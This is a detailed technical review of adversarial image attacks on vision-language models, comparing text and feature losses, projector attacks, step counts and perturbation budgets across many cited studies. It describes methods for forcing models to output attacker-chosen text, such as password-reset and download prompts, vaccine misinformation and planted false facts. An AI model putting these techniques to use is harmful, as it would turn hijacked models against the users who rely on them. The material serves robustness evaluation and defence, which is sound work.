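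An attack that reaches the desired embedding may not produce the desired text, because the answer also depends on the projector, the prompt and what the language model learned from text. CLIP's encoder produces one vector that summarizes the whole image, called the class token, and one vector for each patch. CLIP compares the class token with captions, but LLaVA passes only the patch vectors to its language model, so an attack on the class token affects LLaVA's answer indirectly.

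### Matching a text or matching an image

Zhao and colleagues compared the two targeted forms. They paired photographs from ImageNet with random COCO captions as targets. For the image-to-image form, they first used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to generate a picture from each caption. They ran each attack for 100 PGD steps at 8/255 on a surrogate, a public model that stands in for the VLM under attack.

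On one surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32, the original photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to their target captions. Perturbing the photographs to match the captions' embeddings raised this to 0.570, while matching the generated pictures' embeddings raised it only to 0.302. Each perturbation took about 0.6 seconds to compute.

The order reversed on the VLMs. The scores below give the similarity between each model's answer and the target caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders:

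| Model tested | Original image | Text matching | Image matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The paper gives identical text-matching figures for BLIP-2 and its predecessor BLIP in every column. This may be a misprint, but MiniGPT-4 shows the same pattern.

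Zhao and colleagues suggest that text matching overfits. Their reference scores support this, since generated pictures that show what the caption describes scored only 0.313 on the same surrogate. Text matching's score of 0.570 is far above that, so the perturbed photograph has an embedding unlike that of an ordinary picture of the target. Raising this particular score need not make another model interpret the photograph as the target scene. Image matching stops near 0.302 because it targets the embedding of an actual picture.

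Later results suggest that much of the problem came from the surrogate. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, repeated both attacks using the same encoder as the attacked model. BLIP-2 scored 0.751 with text matching and 0.767 with image matching, so the gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.016. LLaVA, which had looked almost immune in the first study with scores near 0.40, reached 0.667 and 0.689. The new attacks also used 200 steps and a momentum method, so the encoder may not explain the whole change, but LLaVA's earlier scores are still poor evidence of robustness.

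Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of this themselves. Starting from the image-matching result, they queried the model and adjusted the picture to bring the model's answers closer to the caption. This raised LLaVA's score from 0.400 to 0.542 and Img2Prompt's from 0.476 to 0.791.

### Disrupting the encoder without a target

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the untargeted form, minimising the cosine similarity between the patch vectors of the original and perturbed images, usually with 100 PGD steps of 1/255. The paper tests OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on 500 images from each dataset. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the average caption score on COCO fell from 104.8 to 5.8, and accuracy on TextVQA fell from 33.3% to 8.1%.

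The attack was less effective on VQAv2, where it reduced accuracy from 66.2% to 36.3%. Mei and colleagues suspect that question answering depends less on the image, and found that the language model gave the prompt more weight in this task than in captioning. Many VQAv2 questions also have short answers, such as "yes", that a model can guess without seeing the image.

The same researchers compared this attack with Auto-PGD on the text loss, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and a budget of 4/255. They computed text-loss perturbations for one task at a time and tested them on all three:

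| Loss used to compute the perturbation | COCO caption score | VQAv2 accuracy | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| Text loss, COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| Text loss, VQAv2 answers | 58.5 | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| Text loss, OK-VQA answers | 43.8 | 53.3% | 14.6% |
| Encoder features | 7.1 | 38.4% | 21.9% |

On both question sets, the text loss did the most damage when the attack and the test used the same task. When the task changed, the feature loss was always stronger. The feature loss was also stronger on captions, but it doesn't necessarily find the worst case there. Schlarmann and Hein's combination of several text-loss attacks lowered the caption score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to zero, compared with 7.1 and 10.1% for the encoder attack.

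Mei and colleagues estimate that that combination would take 41.9 hours on the full COCO test, compared with 25.5 hours for Auto-PGD alone and 8.5 hours for the encoder attack, both at 100 steps. The encoder attack is therefore about three times as fast as Auto-PGD alone for runs of equal length. The paper's headline eightfold saving compares the combination with an encoder attack that uses only 50 steps and a larger budget.

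The two losses also produce different mistakes. In the examples that Mei and colleagues show, captions under the text loss often keep part of the original sentence, such as "in the water" or "running", while captions under the feature loss describe something unrelated, such as food or a game controller. This is likely because the text loss is an average over tokens, so the attack can make it high by ruining one word and leaving the rest of the sentence intact. For example, if the model gives the three tokens of "A herd of" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the average loss is 0.57. Lowering only the probability of "herd", to 0.0001, raises the average to 3.34.

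The attack's strength depends heavily on the choice of feature loss. At 4/255, attacking the patch vectors with cosine similarity reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score to 7.1. Attacking the class token instead left the score at 25.5, and using Euclidean distance between the patch vectors left it at 39.6. Mei and colleagues attribute the Euclidean result to the change being concentrated in a few dimensions, to which the projector may be insensitive. An evaluator who tried only Euclidean distance would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness at this perturbation size.

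### Attacking through the projector

How much of a change in the features survives the projector? For a linear projector, Mei and colleagues derive a lower limit:

change after the projector ≥ σ × change before it

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the projector's weight matrix, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The measured value for LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 0.6, which would mean that at least 60% of the change gets through. However, LLaVA-1.5 uses a small multilayer network as its projector, so a limit derived for a single matrix doesn't strictly apply. A large change in the projected vectors also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer.

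Other projectors discard far more information. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former, a small transformer that passes the language model only what 32 query vectors collect from the image. An attack on the encoder may therefore use part of its perturbation budget to change features that never reach the language model. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, gives this as a reason to attack the projector's output vectors.

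Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the idea with untargeted attacks. Starting from random noise, they used 20 PGD steps at 8/255 to maximise the mean squared change in either the encoder's output or the projector's output. They tested the attacks on 2,000 questions from VQAv2.

| Model | Projector | No attack | Loss on encoder output | Loss on projector output |
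|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-XL | Q-Former | 72.4% | 43.5% | 34.2% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Q-Former | 75.5% | 44.9% | 41.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | multilayer network | 77.3% | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | multilayer network | 78.6% | 70.6% | 72.9% |

Attacking through the Q-Former was clearly more effective than attacking the encoder alone. Attacking through LLaVA's projector was slightly less effective than attacking the encoder alone, even when the researchers averaged LLaVA's 576 visual tokens down to 36. They conclude that the Q-Former's design, not its small number of tokens, creates the extra weakness, and they recommend LLaVA's kind of projector where security matters.

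The comparison between encoder and projector losses is useful, but the LLaVA figures are weak evidence that the model is safe. Mei and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 to 38.4% with half the perturbation budget, using cosine similarity and 100 steps. Even with Euclidean distance, they reduced it to 53.6%. The accuracy of about 70% in the table is therefore due more to a weak loss and a short run than to the model's robustness.

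Cao and colleagues use the Q-Former for targeted attacks. They take a version that has learned to connect pictures with captions but that nobody has yet tuned for a particular language model, and combine three losses from its training:

- a contrastive loss, which brings the most similar of the 32 query outputs closer to the target text's embedding;
- a generation loss, which is the cross-entropy of the target text when the Q-Former's own small text network writes the caption;
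- a matching loss, which trains the perturbation to make a classifier judge that the image and the target text belong together.

Each loss also pushes the image away from its original caption. For captioning, the researchers add a loss on the encoder's output. The generation loss contributed most in their tests, so the method is partly a text-loss attack that uses a much smaller model instead of the full language model.

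With a perturbation size of 8/255 and 200 steps, the attack produced BLIP-2 answers with an average similarity of 0.827 to the target captions, compared with 0.767 for image matching. The gain was smaller on LLaVA, which has no Q-Former (0.708 against 0.689). When the target was a false answer to one particular question, the attack succeeded on 83.0% of images with BLIP-2, against 70.2% for text matching and 64.0% for image matching. Text matching beat image matching on all five models in this test, so Zhao and colleagues' ranking doesn't hold for every task.

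### An exact string, a topic or mere disruption

| Loss | Exact string | Topic | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss, untargeted | No | No | Yes, strongest on the task attacked |
| Text loss, targeted | Yes | Only through one chosen wording | Only as a side effect |
| Feature loss, untargeted | No | No | Yes, across tasks |
| Feature loss towards a text | No | Yes, loosely | Only as a side effect |
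| Feature loss towards an image | No | Yes, with more visual detail | Only as a side effect |

Only the targeted text loss specifies the exact wording of the output. An attacker who wants the model to write "Please reset your password" cannot easily express this as a feature target, because the sentence doesn't describe any particular scene. Matching the features of a picture of those words might lead the model to write "a screen showing a message" instead. Even with the text loss, a low value under teacher forcing doesn't ensure that the model will write the string when it generates freely.

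The text loss can be too narrow when the target is a topic. Zhang and colleagues compared the text and feature losses on Qwen3-VL with the same image pairs and budgets. Their text loss targeted a sentence naming the target image's main object, in answer to one fixed prompt. Their feature loss matched each visual token after the projector with the token at the same position in the target image. It also matched the extra visual vectors that Qwen3-VL feeds into early layers of its language model.

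At 4/255, the feature loss produced the 38.2% strict success rate mentioned earlier, while the text loss reached about 24%. The strict definition tests several questions, which favours a loss that doesn't depend on the prompt. The text loss did better only on the question used to compute the perturbation. It was especially poor at making the model deny that the original object was there, since nothing in the loss refers to that object.

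Feature targets differ in how much of a scene they specify. In *Replace-then-Perturb*, Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) show a problem with using only a phrase as the target. When they tried to make LLaVA-1.5 describe a helmet in place of the number 31, matching the text embedding produced answers about a helmet, but the model's answer to which part of a person was visible was a head. They instead edited the photograph, replacing only the chosen object, and matched the patch vectors of the edited version.

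They tested this on 100 images with about ten questions each, counting how often the attacked model's answer was closer to its answer for the edited photograph than to its answer for the original. At 16/255, with the same basic optimiser, targeting the edited photograph gave 62.5% and targeting the text embedding gave 60.7%. At 8/255 the text embedding did better, with 55.3% against 50.5%. A version that also pushed the features away from the original photograph and applied random transformations during the attack reached 76.8% at 16/255, so most of the improvement came from those additions rather than the more detailed target.

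## Why a targeted attack takes more steps than an untargeted one

Attacks that must produce an exact sentence usually need many more steps than attacks that only have to degrade the answer. Schlarmann and Hein measured the difference by running both kinds of attack on one model, with the same optimiser and budget, for 1 to 5,000 steps.

### Results by number of steps

The researchers attacked the 9-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo, which joins a CLIP image encoder to the language model MPT-7B. They used Auto-PGD (APGD) with an initial step size of ε instead of the usual 2ε because they found that this made the attack stronger. They ran it on 100 COCO photographs, with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and a prompt without example images.

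| APGD steps | Untargeted: caption score (CIDEr) | Targeted: exact caption in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

The model's caption score is about 84 on unperturbed photographs, and ten untargeted steps cut it by more than half. Ten targeted steps did not produce the target caption for any image.

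The two columns use different measures, so the gap can't be expressed as a single ratio. A rough comparison is how many steps each attack took to get halfway to its result at 5,000 steps. The untargeted attack took at most 10 and the targeted attack took between 100 and 500, which is at least ten times as many. Neither attack had clearly levelled off by the end. The caption score was still falling and remained above 3, which is roughly the score of shuffled human captions. With only 100 images, chance could shift a success rate by up to about ten percentage points, far too little to explain a rise from 12% to 83%.

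Targeted perturbations at this budget were also easier to disrupt. Schlarmann and Hein took perturbations from 500-step runs, kept the largest 60% of the pixel changes and set the rest to zero. The untargeted perturbations still lowered the caption score to 24.99, but the targeted ones needed more of their changes to remain effective.

### One wrong token or every right one

Because greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, the two attacks have to meet very different conditions:

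untargeted: at some position, some other token is more probable than the correct one

targeted: at every position, the target token is more probable than every other token

Qwen2.5-VL has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. To produce a 12-token target, a targeted attack has to make each target token score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, which means about 1.8 million comparisons have to hold at once. An untargeted attack has to reverse only one comparison, but the change has to affect a word that matters to the meaning, since "A group of horses" differs from "A herd of horses" but is still correct.

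After one wrong word, the model generates later words that fit the mistake. For example, "in an enclosure" is a natural continuation of "A giraffe", so the attack doesn't have to force each later word separately.

He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Few Tokens Matter*, tested how many positions in a caption an untargeted attack needs to disrupt. They calculated the entropy at each position, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They then used PGD at 8/255 to raise the entropy at only the 20% of positions where it was highest. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, this damaged the captions at least as much as attacking every position. Only about 2% of the captions remained accurate and safe.

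The same researchers also found evidence that a model's earlier mistakes affect its later output. They removed a perturbed image but kept the text the model had written about it, then had the model predict the next tokens at the uncertain positions. The model produced less harmful content than it did with the perturbed image, but more than in an ordinary run, so some of the effect came from the text it had already written.

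Earlier words also help a targeted attack, but less than they help an untargeted one. If the target is "Please reset your password", the word "password" is easy to predict after "reset your". But the attack must still make "Please" more probable than "A" as the first word of the caption, and one wrong word anywhere prevents an exact match.

Suppose a target has 12 tokens, each with a loss of 5 nats under teacher forcing, for a total of 60 nats. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a loss of 5 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. Greedy decoding always picks a token whose probability exceeds 50% (a loss below 0.69 nats), so the attack can succeed without reducing the loss to zero. Reducing all 12 tokens to that threshold would bring the total to 8.3 nats, which means removing about 52 nats.

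Suppose that after "A" the model gives "herd" a probability of 0.4 and "giraffe" 0.001. To replace "herd" with "giraffe", an untargeted attack has to close a gap of ln(0.4 ÷ 0.001), or about 6 nats, at one position. It could instead promote any other wrong word that is easier.

The number of steps doesn't rise in direct proportion to the nats, because one step can lower the loss on several tokens at once. Write g₁ᵢ to g₁₂ᵢ for the gradients of the 12 token losses at pixel value i. By the linear approximation, a sign step of size α lowers the total loss by

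α × (the sum over all i of |g₁ᵢ + g₂ᵢ + … + g₁₂ᵢ|)

If the 12 gradients have the same sign at every pixel, the total falls about 12 times as fast as the loss on one token would, and a longer text takes no extra steps. If the gradients are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total falls only about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12). Reducing the total by 52 nats at that rate would take about two and a half times as many steps as closing a gap of 6 nats at one position. If the gradients mostly oppose one another, the attack takes even more steps.

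This estimate is well below the tenfold gap on OpenFlamingo, so the number of tokens is probably only part of the explanation. The estimate assumes that the gradients stay constant and that pixels can keep moving. But at a budget of 1/255, one step of size ε can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of its allowed range. The rest of the run is mainly a search for a combination of changes that works for all the tokens together, which is much harder when only one string counts as success.

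### Length and wording of the target

Schlarmann and Hein also compared a four-word target with an eight-word one. They used 500 steps throughout, the most their computing resources allowed. In some tests the prompt also contained four example images with captions, and the attacker could perturb either the photograph alone or the photograph and all four examples.

| Target and prompt | Images perturbed | Success at 1/255 | Success at 4/255 |
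|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password", no examples | Photograph | 51.66% | 100% |
| "Please reset your password", four examples | Photograph | 53.20% | 100% |
| "Please reset your password", four examples | All five | 86.00% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", no examples | Photograph | 4.00% | 83.80% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", four examples | Photograph | 4.3% | 89.3% |
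| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", four examples | All five | 23.20% | 100% |

The eight-word target was much harder to produce than the four-word one. At 1/255 without examples, the attack succeeded 51.66% of the time with the four-word target. If producing eight words were like succeeding twice, independently, with a four-word target, the rate would be about 27% (0.5166 squared), but it was 4%. The two sentences also differ in content, and a caption model may be more likely to produce one of them regardless of length, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from length.

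The attack can exceed the 4% success rate. Schlarmann and Hein observed that the longer target became easier to produce at 1/255 when they increased the run from 500 to 5,000 steps. Perturbing all five images, which gives the attack control over more pixels, raised the success rate at 1/255 from 53.20% to 86.00% for the short target and from 4.3% to 23.20% for the long one.

*Robust CLIP* (2024) reports a similar result for LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Targeted attacks at 2/255 succeeded in 59.3% of cases after 500 steps and in all cases after 10,000. Success at 500 steps varied widely between targets. The attack succeeded on only 7 of 25 images for one target and on all 25 for another. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for every target.

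### One word, many questions

The gap can be just as large when the target is a single word. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) attacked BLIP-2 to protect privacy. They perturbed 200 photographs, aiming to make the model answer "Unknown" to questions about personal details, such as someone's age, while still answering ordinary questions correctly. They used a budget of 16/255 and 1,650 PGD steps of 1/255.

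The targeted attack's success levelled off after about 600 steps. An untargeted version only had to change the answers to the private questions, and its success levelled off after about 20 to 30 steps. At this step size, a pixel takes 16 steps to reach the edge of the perturbation budget, so the untargeted attack had almost finished by the time it could use the full budget.

These step counts don't transfer directly to an attack on one question. Each perturbation had to work for many questions, including some that the researchers had not used to compute it, and the optimiser worked through the questions in turn. Some steps were also used to preserve the ordinary answers. The target was only one word, so its length cannot explain the gap, but that word had to be the model's most likely output for every private question.

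The untargeted criterion was also very lenient, since any answer that differed from the original counted as a success. When Bai and colleagues rotated the perturbed images, changed their brightness or processed them in three other ways, untargeted success was 100% in every case. Targeted success fell from 93.0% to between 62.0% and 81.8%.

The attack succeeded on 99.0% of private questions with the target "0" and 98.5% with "I am sorry", but only 35.5% with "metaphor". Bai and colleagues conclude that success did not follow the target's length or meaning. A plausible explanation is that "0" and "I am sorry" are fairly natural replies to a question, so they start with a lower loss than "metaphor". The paper doesn't report the starting losses needed to test this.

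With enough steps, nearly every answer that the targeted attack changed became the one the attacker wanted. After 1,650 steps, the answer had changed for 93.1% of private questions and had become the target, "Unknown", for 93.0%.

### Perturbations tested on other models

Researchers had already seen the same pattern in image classifiers when they computed perturbations on one model and tested them on another. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found that untargeted attacks converged quickly, while targeted attacks kept improving well past the 20 or so steps that earlier studies had allowed. In one test, targeted success rose from 29.3% after 20 steps to 63.3% after 100 and 72.5% after 300. A classifier's target is a single label, so this is another case in which the gap appears without a long target string.

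The same study varied how plausible the target was. The attack succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the label that the classifier already ranked second, and 52.8% of the time when it was the label ranked last out of 1,000. An attack on the second-ranked label is close to an untargeted attack, because it promotes the strongest alternative to the top label. This suggests that difficulty increases continuously as the target becomes less plausible, and that an unusual sentence is much harder to target than any classifier label. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, illustrates the difference in scale by comparing the ten labels of CIFAR10 with roughly 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words.

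When the attacker has no access to the tested model, longer runs may not close the gap between targeted and untargeted success. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of such attacks on classifiers, reports that targeted attacks remained harder even with extra steps and a larger budget. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) perturbed photographs of ten public figures so that each would resemble each of the others to a set of public CLIP models, using 15,000 steps and a budget of 8/255. Four commercial VLMs then failed to name the person actually shown 84% to 96% of the time, but named the target person only 22% to 54% of the time. Both ranges come from the same perturbed images, so they differ only because success is defined differently.

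The number of steps a targeted attack needs varies greatly between methods. In one study, most of the improvement came in the first 10,000 steps. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), average success on six commercial models rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was slightly lower at 400 (82.5%) and 500 (84.5%). *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also reports higher targeted success with more steps, and suggests that more robust models benefit more from longer runs.

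### Equal step counts in published comparisons

Some papers give both kinds of attack the same number of steps. Zini and colleagues, for instance, used 50 in every experiment. This equalises the computation, but the number of steps that is enough for an untargeted attack may be only a small fraction of what a targeted one needs.

The OpenFlamingo results show how misleading a short run can be for targeted attacks. A paper that used 10 steps for both attacks would report that an attacker can ruin the model's captions but cannot choose them. With 100 steps, it would report that targeted attacks occasionally work, and with 5,000, that they usually do. The model, images and perturbation budget are the same in all three cases. Untargeted results also depend on the number of steps, since the caption score fell from 19.39 at 100 steps to 7.49 at 5,000, but even a short run shows that the model is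 vulnerable.

Zini and colleagues' targeted runs may have been long enough. Their budgets are far larger than 1/255, and their attacks don't require an exact sentence, both of which should reduce the number of steps needed. A plot of success against steps would show whether the runs were too short.

Short runs can also distort comparisons between targeted attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared the cross-entropy loss with a logit loss, which raises the target label's raw score before the classifier converts scores into probabilities:

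| Loss used for the targeted attack | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 steps the two losses perform almost equally well, but after 300 they are 30 points apart. Another test in the same paper used several surrogates. In that test, a more complicated loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but lost by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports a more extreme case, in which no targeted method exceeded 1.4% after 10 steps but the best reached 19.6% after 400.

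*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate attacks made without access to a model's weights, notes that untargeted attacks usually run for 10 steps, while targeted attacks have no standard number. In its experiments, most targeted attacks improved when extended from 40 steps to 100. *SoK* recommends continuing until the success rate levels off, but notes that an attacker without access to the tested model cannot know the best stopping point in advance.

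## How the size of the perturbation changes what the model says

Extra steps help an attack only if a better perturbation exists within the budget. The gradient roughly indicates how large a budget a particular target needs.

### A linear estimate of the budget

Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, a perturbation of size ε changes the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this result for image classifiers. Rearranging it gives the budget:

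ε needed ≈ loss to remove ÷ (|g₁| + … + |g_n|)

In an invented example, pixels run from 0 to 1 and the absolute gradients of the target's total loss sum to 3,000. To first order, changing every pixel by one brightness level can then lower the loss by 3,000 ÷ 255, or about 12 nats, so budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 can lower it by about 47 and 94 nats. The 12-token target in the previous section started with a loss of 60 nats. Removing all of it would take a budget of about 5/255, while removing 52 nats, which is enough for greedy decoding, would take 4.4/255.

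An untargeted attack that has to close a gap of 6 nats at one position needs a much smaller budget. Even if the gradient sum for that position were only 1,000, about 1.5/255 would be enough.

The sum also tends to grow with the size of the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in many standard classifiers, before training, it grows with the square root of the number of input values. In their experiments it still grew with image size after training, although strong regularisation weakened the effect. If VLMs behave similarly, doubling an image's width and height would halve the budget an attack needs, so 4/255 would be a harsher test on a large image than on a small one.

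This estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the pixels change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated in their classifiers, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found average gradient errors above 250% in theirs, so the estimate may be far off. It must fail for large budgets, because the loss cannot fall below zero. In the example, the formula predicts that a budget of 8/255 lowers the loss by 94 nats, but the target's loss is only 60 nats at the start. The last few nats also take a larger perturbation to remove than the first few, since the gradient of a token's loss shrinks as its probability approaches 1. But PGD may also move the image to a point where the loss is steeper than it was at the start, and then a smaller perturbation than estimated is enough. The formula is therefore a guide only to the order of magnitude, and the perturbation needed may be larger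 or smaller than it predicts.

### Four open models at 13 to 51 levels

The estimate suggests that untargeted success should level off at a small budget, while targeted success should keep rising at larger ones. Zini and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on four open VLMs with budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, or about 13, 26 and 51 brightness levels. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with target photographs, ran every attack for 50 steps and averaged the results over four runs.

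| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.10 | Untargeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

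Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time at every budget, so a larger budget could add little. Targeted attacks became much more successful with a larger budget only on Qwen2.5-VL. Their success rate rose six points and then fell one on Granite, rose three points on FastVLM, and stayed at about 2% on Phi-3.5. Most of the targeted rates varied by one or two points between runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

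Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5 as highly robust and suggest studying its architecture for that reason. I would not conclude that it is robust just because its results barely change as the perturbation grows.

With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could replace the source photograph with the target photograph, and the model would describe the target. The best achievable success rate must therefore become high at some budget. Either that happens only above 51 levels, or the search missed perturbations within the budget that would have worked.

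Zhang and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL by matching visual tokens over 500 steps. With a budget of 8 levels (8/255), they met their strict definition of success on 66.1% of image pairs. Zini and colleagues attacked the 3-billion-parameter version with 50 steps and reached only 9.2%, despite a budget of 13 levels and a more lenient definition of success. This suggests that the optimization, rather than the budget, limited Zini and colleagues' attack. The two studies also used different images and losses, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

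The step size could settle the question, but Zini and colleagues do not report it. They also describe two different updates. They name iterative FGSM in the text, which uses the sign of the gradient, but their pseudocode subtracts α times the raw gradient. With sign steps of 0.001, a pixel could move by at most 0.05 in 50 steps, and all three budgets would produce the same image. With raw-gradient steps, the distance a pixel moves depends on the size of the gradient, which may be tiny for a loss averaged over thousands of embedding values. If few pixels reached a change of 0.05, raising the limit would have had almost no effect, which matches the results for FastVLM and Phi-3.5. The improvement on Qwen2.5-VL suggests that the limit did restrict some pixels for that model.

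Longer runs would have been feasible with a smaller sample. The attack uses only the image encoder, which holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters, depending on the model. It took about 100 seconds per image on Qwen2.5-VL, and at that speed 500 steps would take around 17 minutes. An attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

### One image for every prompt

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) show much more clearly how success depends on the allowed perturbation size. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA with two kinds of target. One was a fixed sentence telling the user to download a guide from a particular website, and the other was the false claim that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome.

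For the fixed sentence, the researchers computed one image intended to produce the sentence whatever the user asked. They optimised it over 52,000 instructions for up to 12 hours, then tested it on 1,000 others, requiring an exact match. For the false fact, they recorded LLaVA's token probabilities under a text prompt stating that the tower had moved. They then optimised an image for up to 30,000 steps to produce the same probabilities without that prompt. They tested this image with 20 questions, such as which river runs beside the tower, and judged the answers by hand.

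| Budget | Fixed sentence | False fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 40% |
| 64/255 | Not tested | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% |

When the maximum perturbation doubled from 2/255 to 4/255, the attack's success rate for the fixed sentence rose from 0% to nearly 100%. The steep jump is less surprising because each rate comes from a single image tested on many instructions. An image that produces the sentence after one instruction will probably produce it after most others, so the 1,000 results are not independent. A slightly better run at 2/255 might have produced a high rate instead of 0%.

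The false fact needed a much larger perturbation than the fixed sentence did. A fixed sentence is the same after every question, so the model can produce it regardless of what the user wrote. With the false fact, the right reply changes with each question, and the model has to combine the image with facts about Rome from its training. The 5% rate at 8/255 is one question out of 20. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the image reached only 85%, compared with 100% for the text prompt it was imitating, so the budget can't explain that gap.

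The fixed sentence fails completely at 2/255, even though Schlarmann and Hein produced a four-word target on about half of their images at 1/255. Their perturbations had to work for only one prompt. An attack that must work for many prompts follows the average of their gradients, and wherever those gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, they partly cancel. This shrinks the sum in the linear estimate, so the attack needs a larger budget. In the extreme case of 100 prompts with unrelated gradients, the sum would be about ten times smaller.

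The two studies also used different models, targets and optimisers. Schlarmann and Hein used APGD, while Bailey and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent and, for the fixed sentence, kept the same learning rate at every budget. Bailey and colleagues' success rates of zero at 1/255 and 2/255 show that this procedure failed on this model, but another might succeed.

A related experiment supports the idea that a shared perturbation needs a larger budget. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) computed a single perturbation to add to many photographs and tested it on models that match images with captions. It performed poorly at 4/255, which they attribute to the budget being too small to hold a pattern that works across images. The attack worked better with larger budgets, but improved more slowly between 12/255 and 16/255.

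### Partial replacement

Many answers fall between the original description and the target, and an exact-match rate counts them all as failures. Zhang and colleagues used separate questions that detect some of them. The table gives two rates for their token-matching attack on 469 image pairs. "Target present" means the model answered that the target object was in the image, and "replaced" means the attack met their strict definition of success.

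| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL: target present | Qwen2.5-VL: replaced | Qwen3-VL: target present | Qwen3-VL: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 79.5% | 33.0% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 96.4% | 66.1% | 98.3% | 64.4% |

On both models, the target object appeared at a smaller budget than was needed to remove the original. At 2/255, more than a third of the images already made the model report an object that wasn't there, so the low strict rate understates the attack's effect. On Qwen3-VL, the strict rate reached 72% at 16/255.

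At intermediate perturbation sizes, the model often merged the two scenes. When the researchers perturbed a photograph of a dog at 4/255 to make Qwen3-VL see a cat, the model described the target image's tabby cat lying on the stone steps from the original photograph. That pair counted as a success because the questions were only about the animals. In a video example, the researchers tried to make the model describe someone peeling a potato instead of a scene from a film. The model described a person peeling something with a knife in the film's outdoor setting, but identified the main object as a banana, which was in neither video.

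Their text-loss attack, by contrast, had a strict rate that stayed near 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, even though 500 steps of 0.5/255 were more than enough to cross the budget. This is probably because each run stopped as soon as every target token was the model's top prediction under teacher forcing, so an attack with a larger budget could stop without using it. The loss also doesn't account for the original object, so a larger budget doesn't help remove it.

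For a third attack, Zhang and colleagues adapted PA-Attack, an existing untargeted method, to match the features of a target image before the projector. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of images for which Qwen3-VL denied the original object rose from 7.5% to 30.9%, but it named the target for fewer than 1% of images at every budget. Poor tuning may account for some of the failure. The researchers kept the step size at 4/255 throughout, so at the smallest budgets one step could move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

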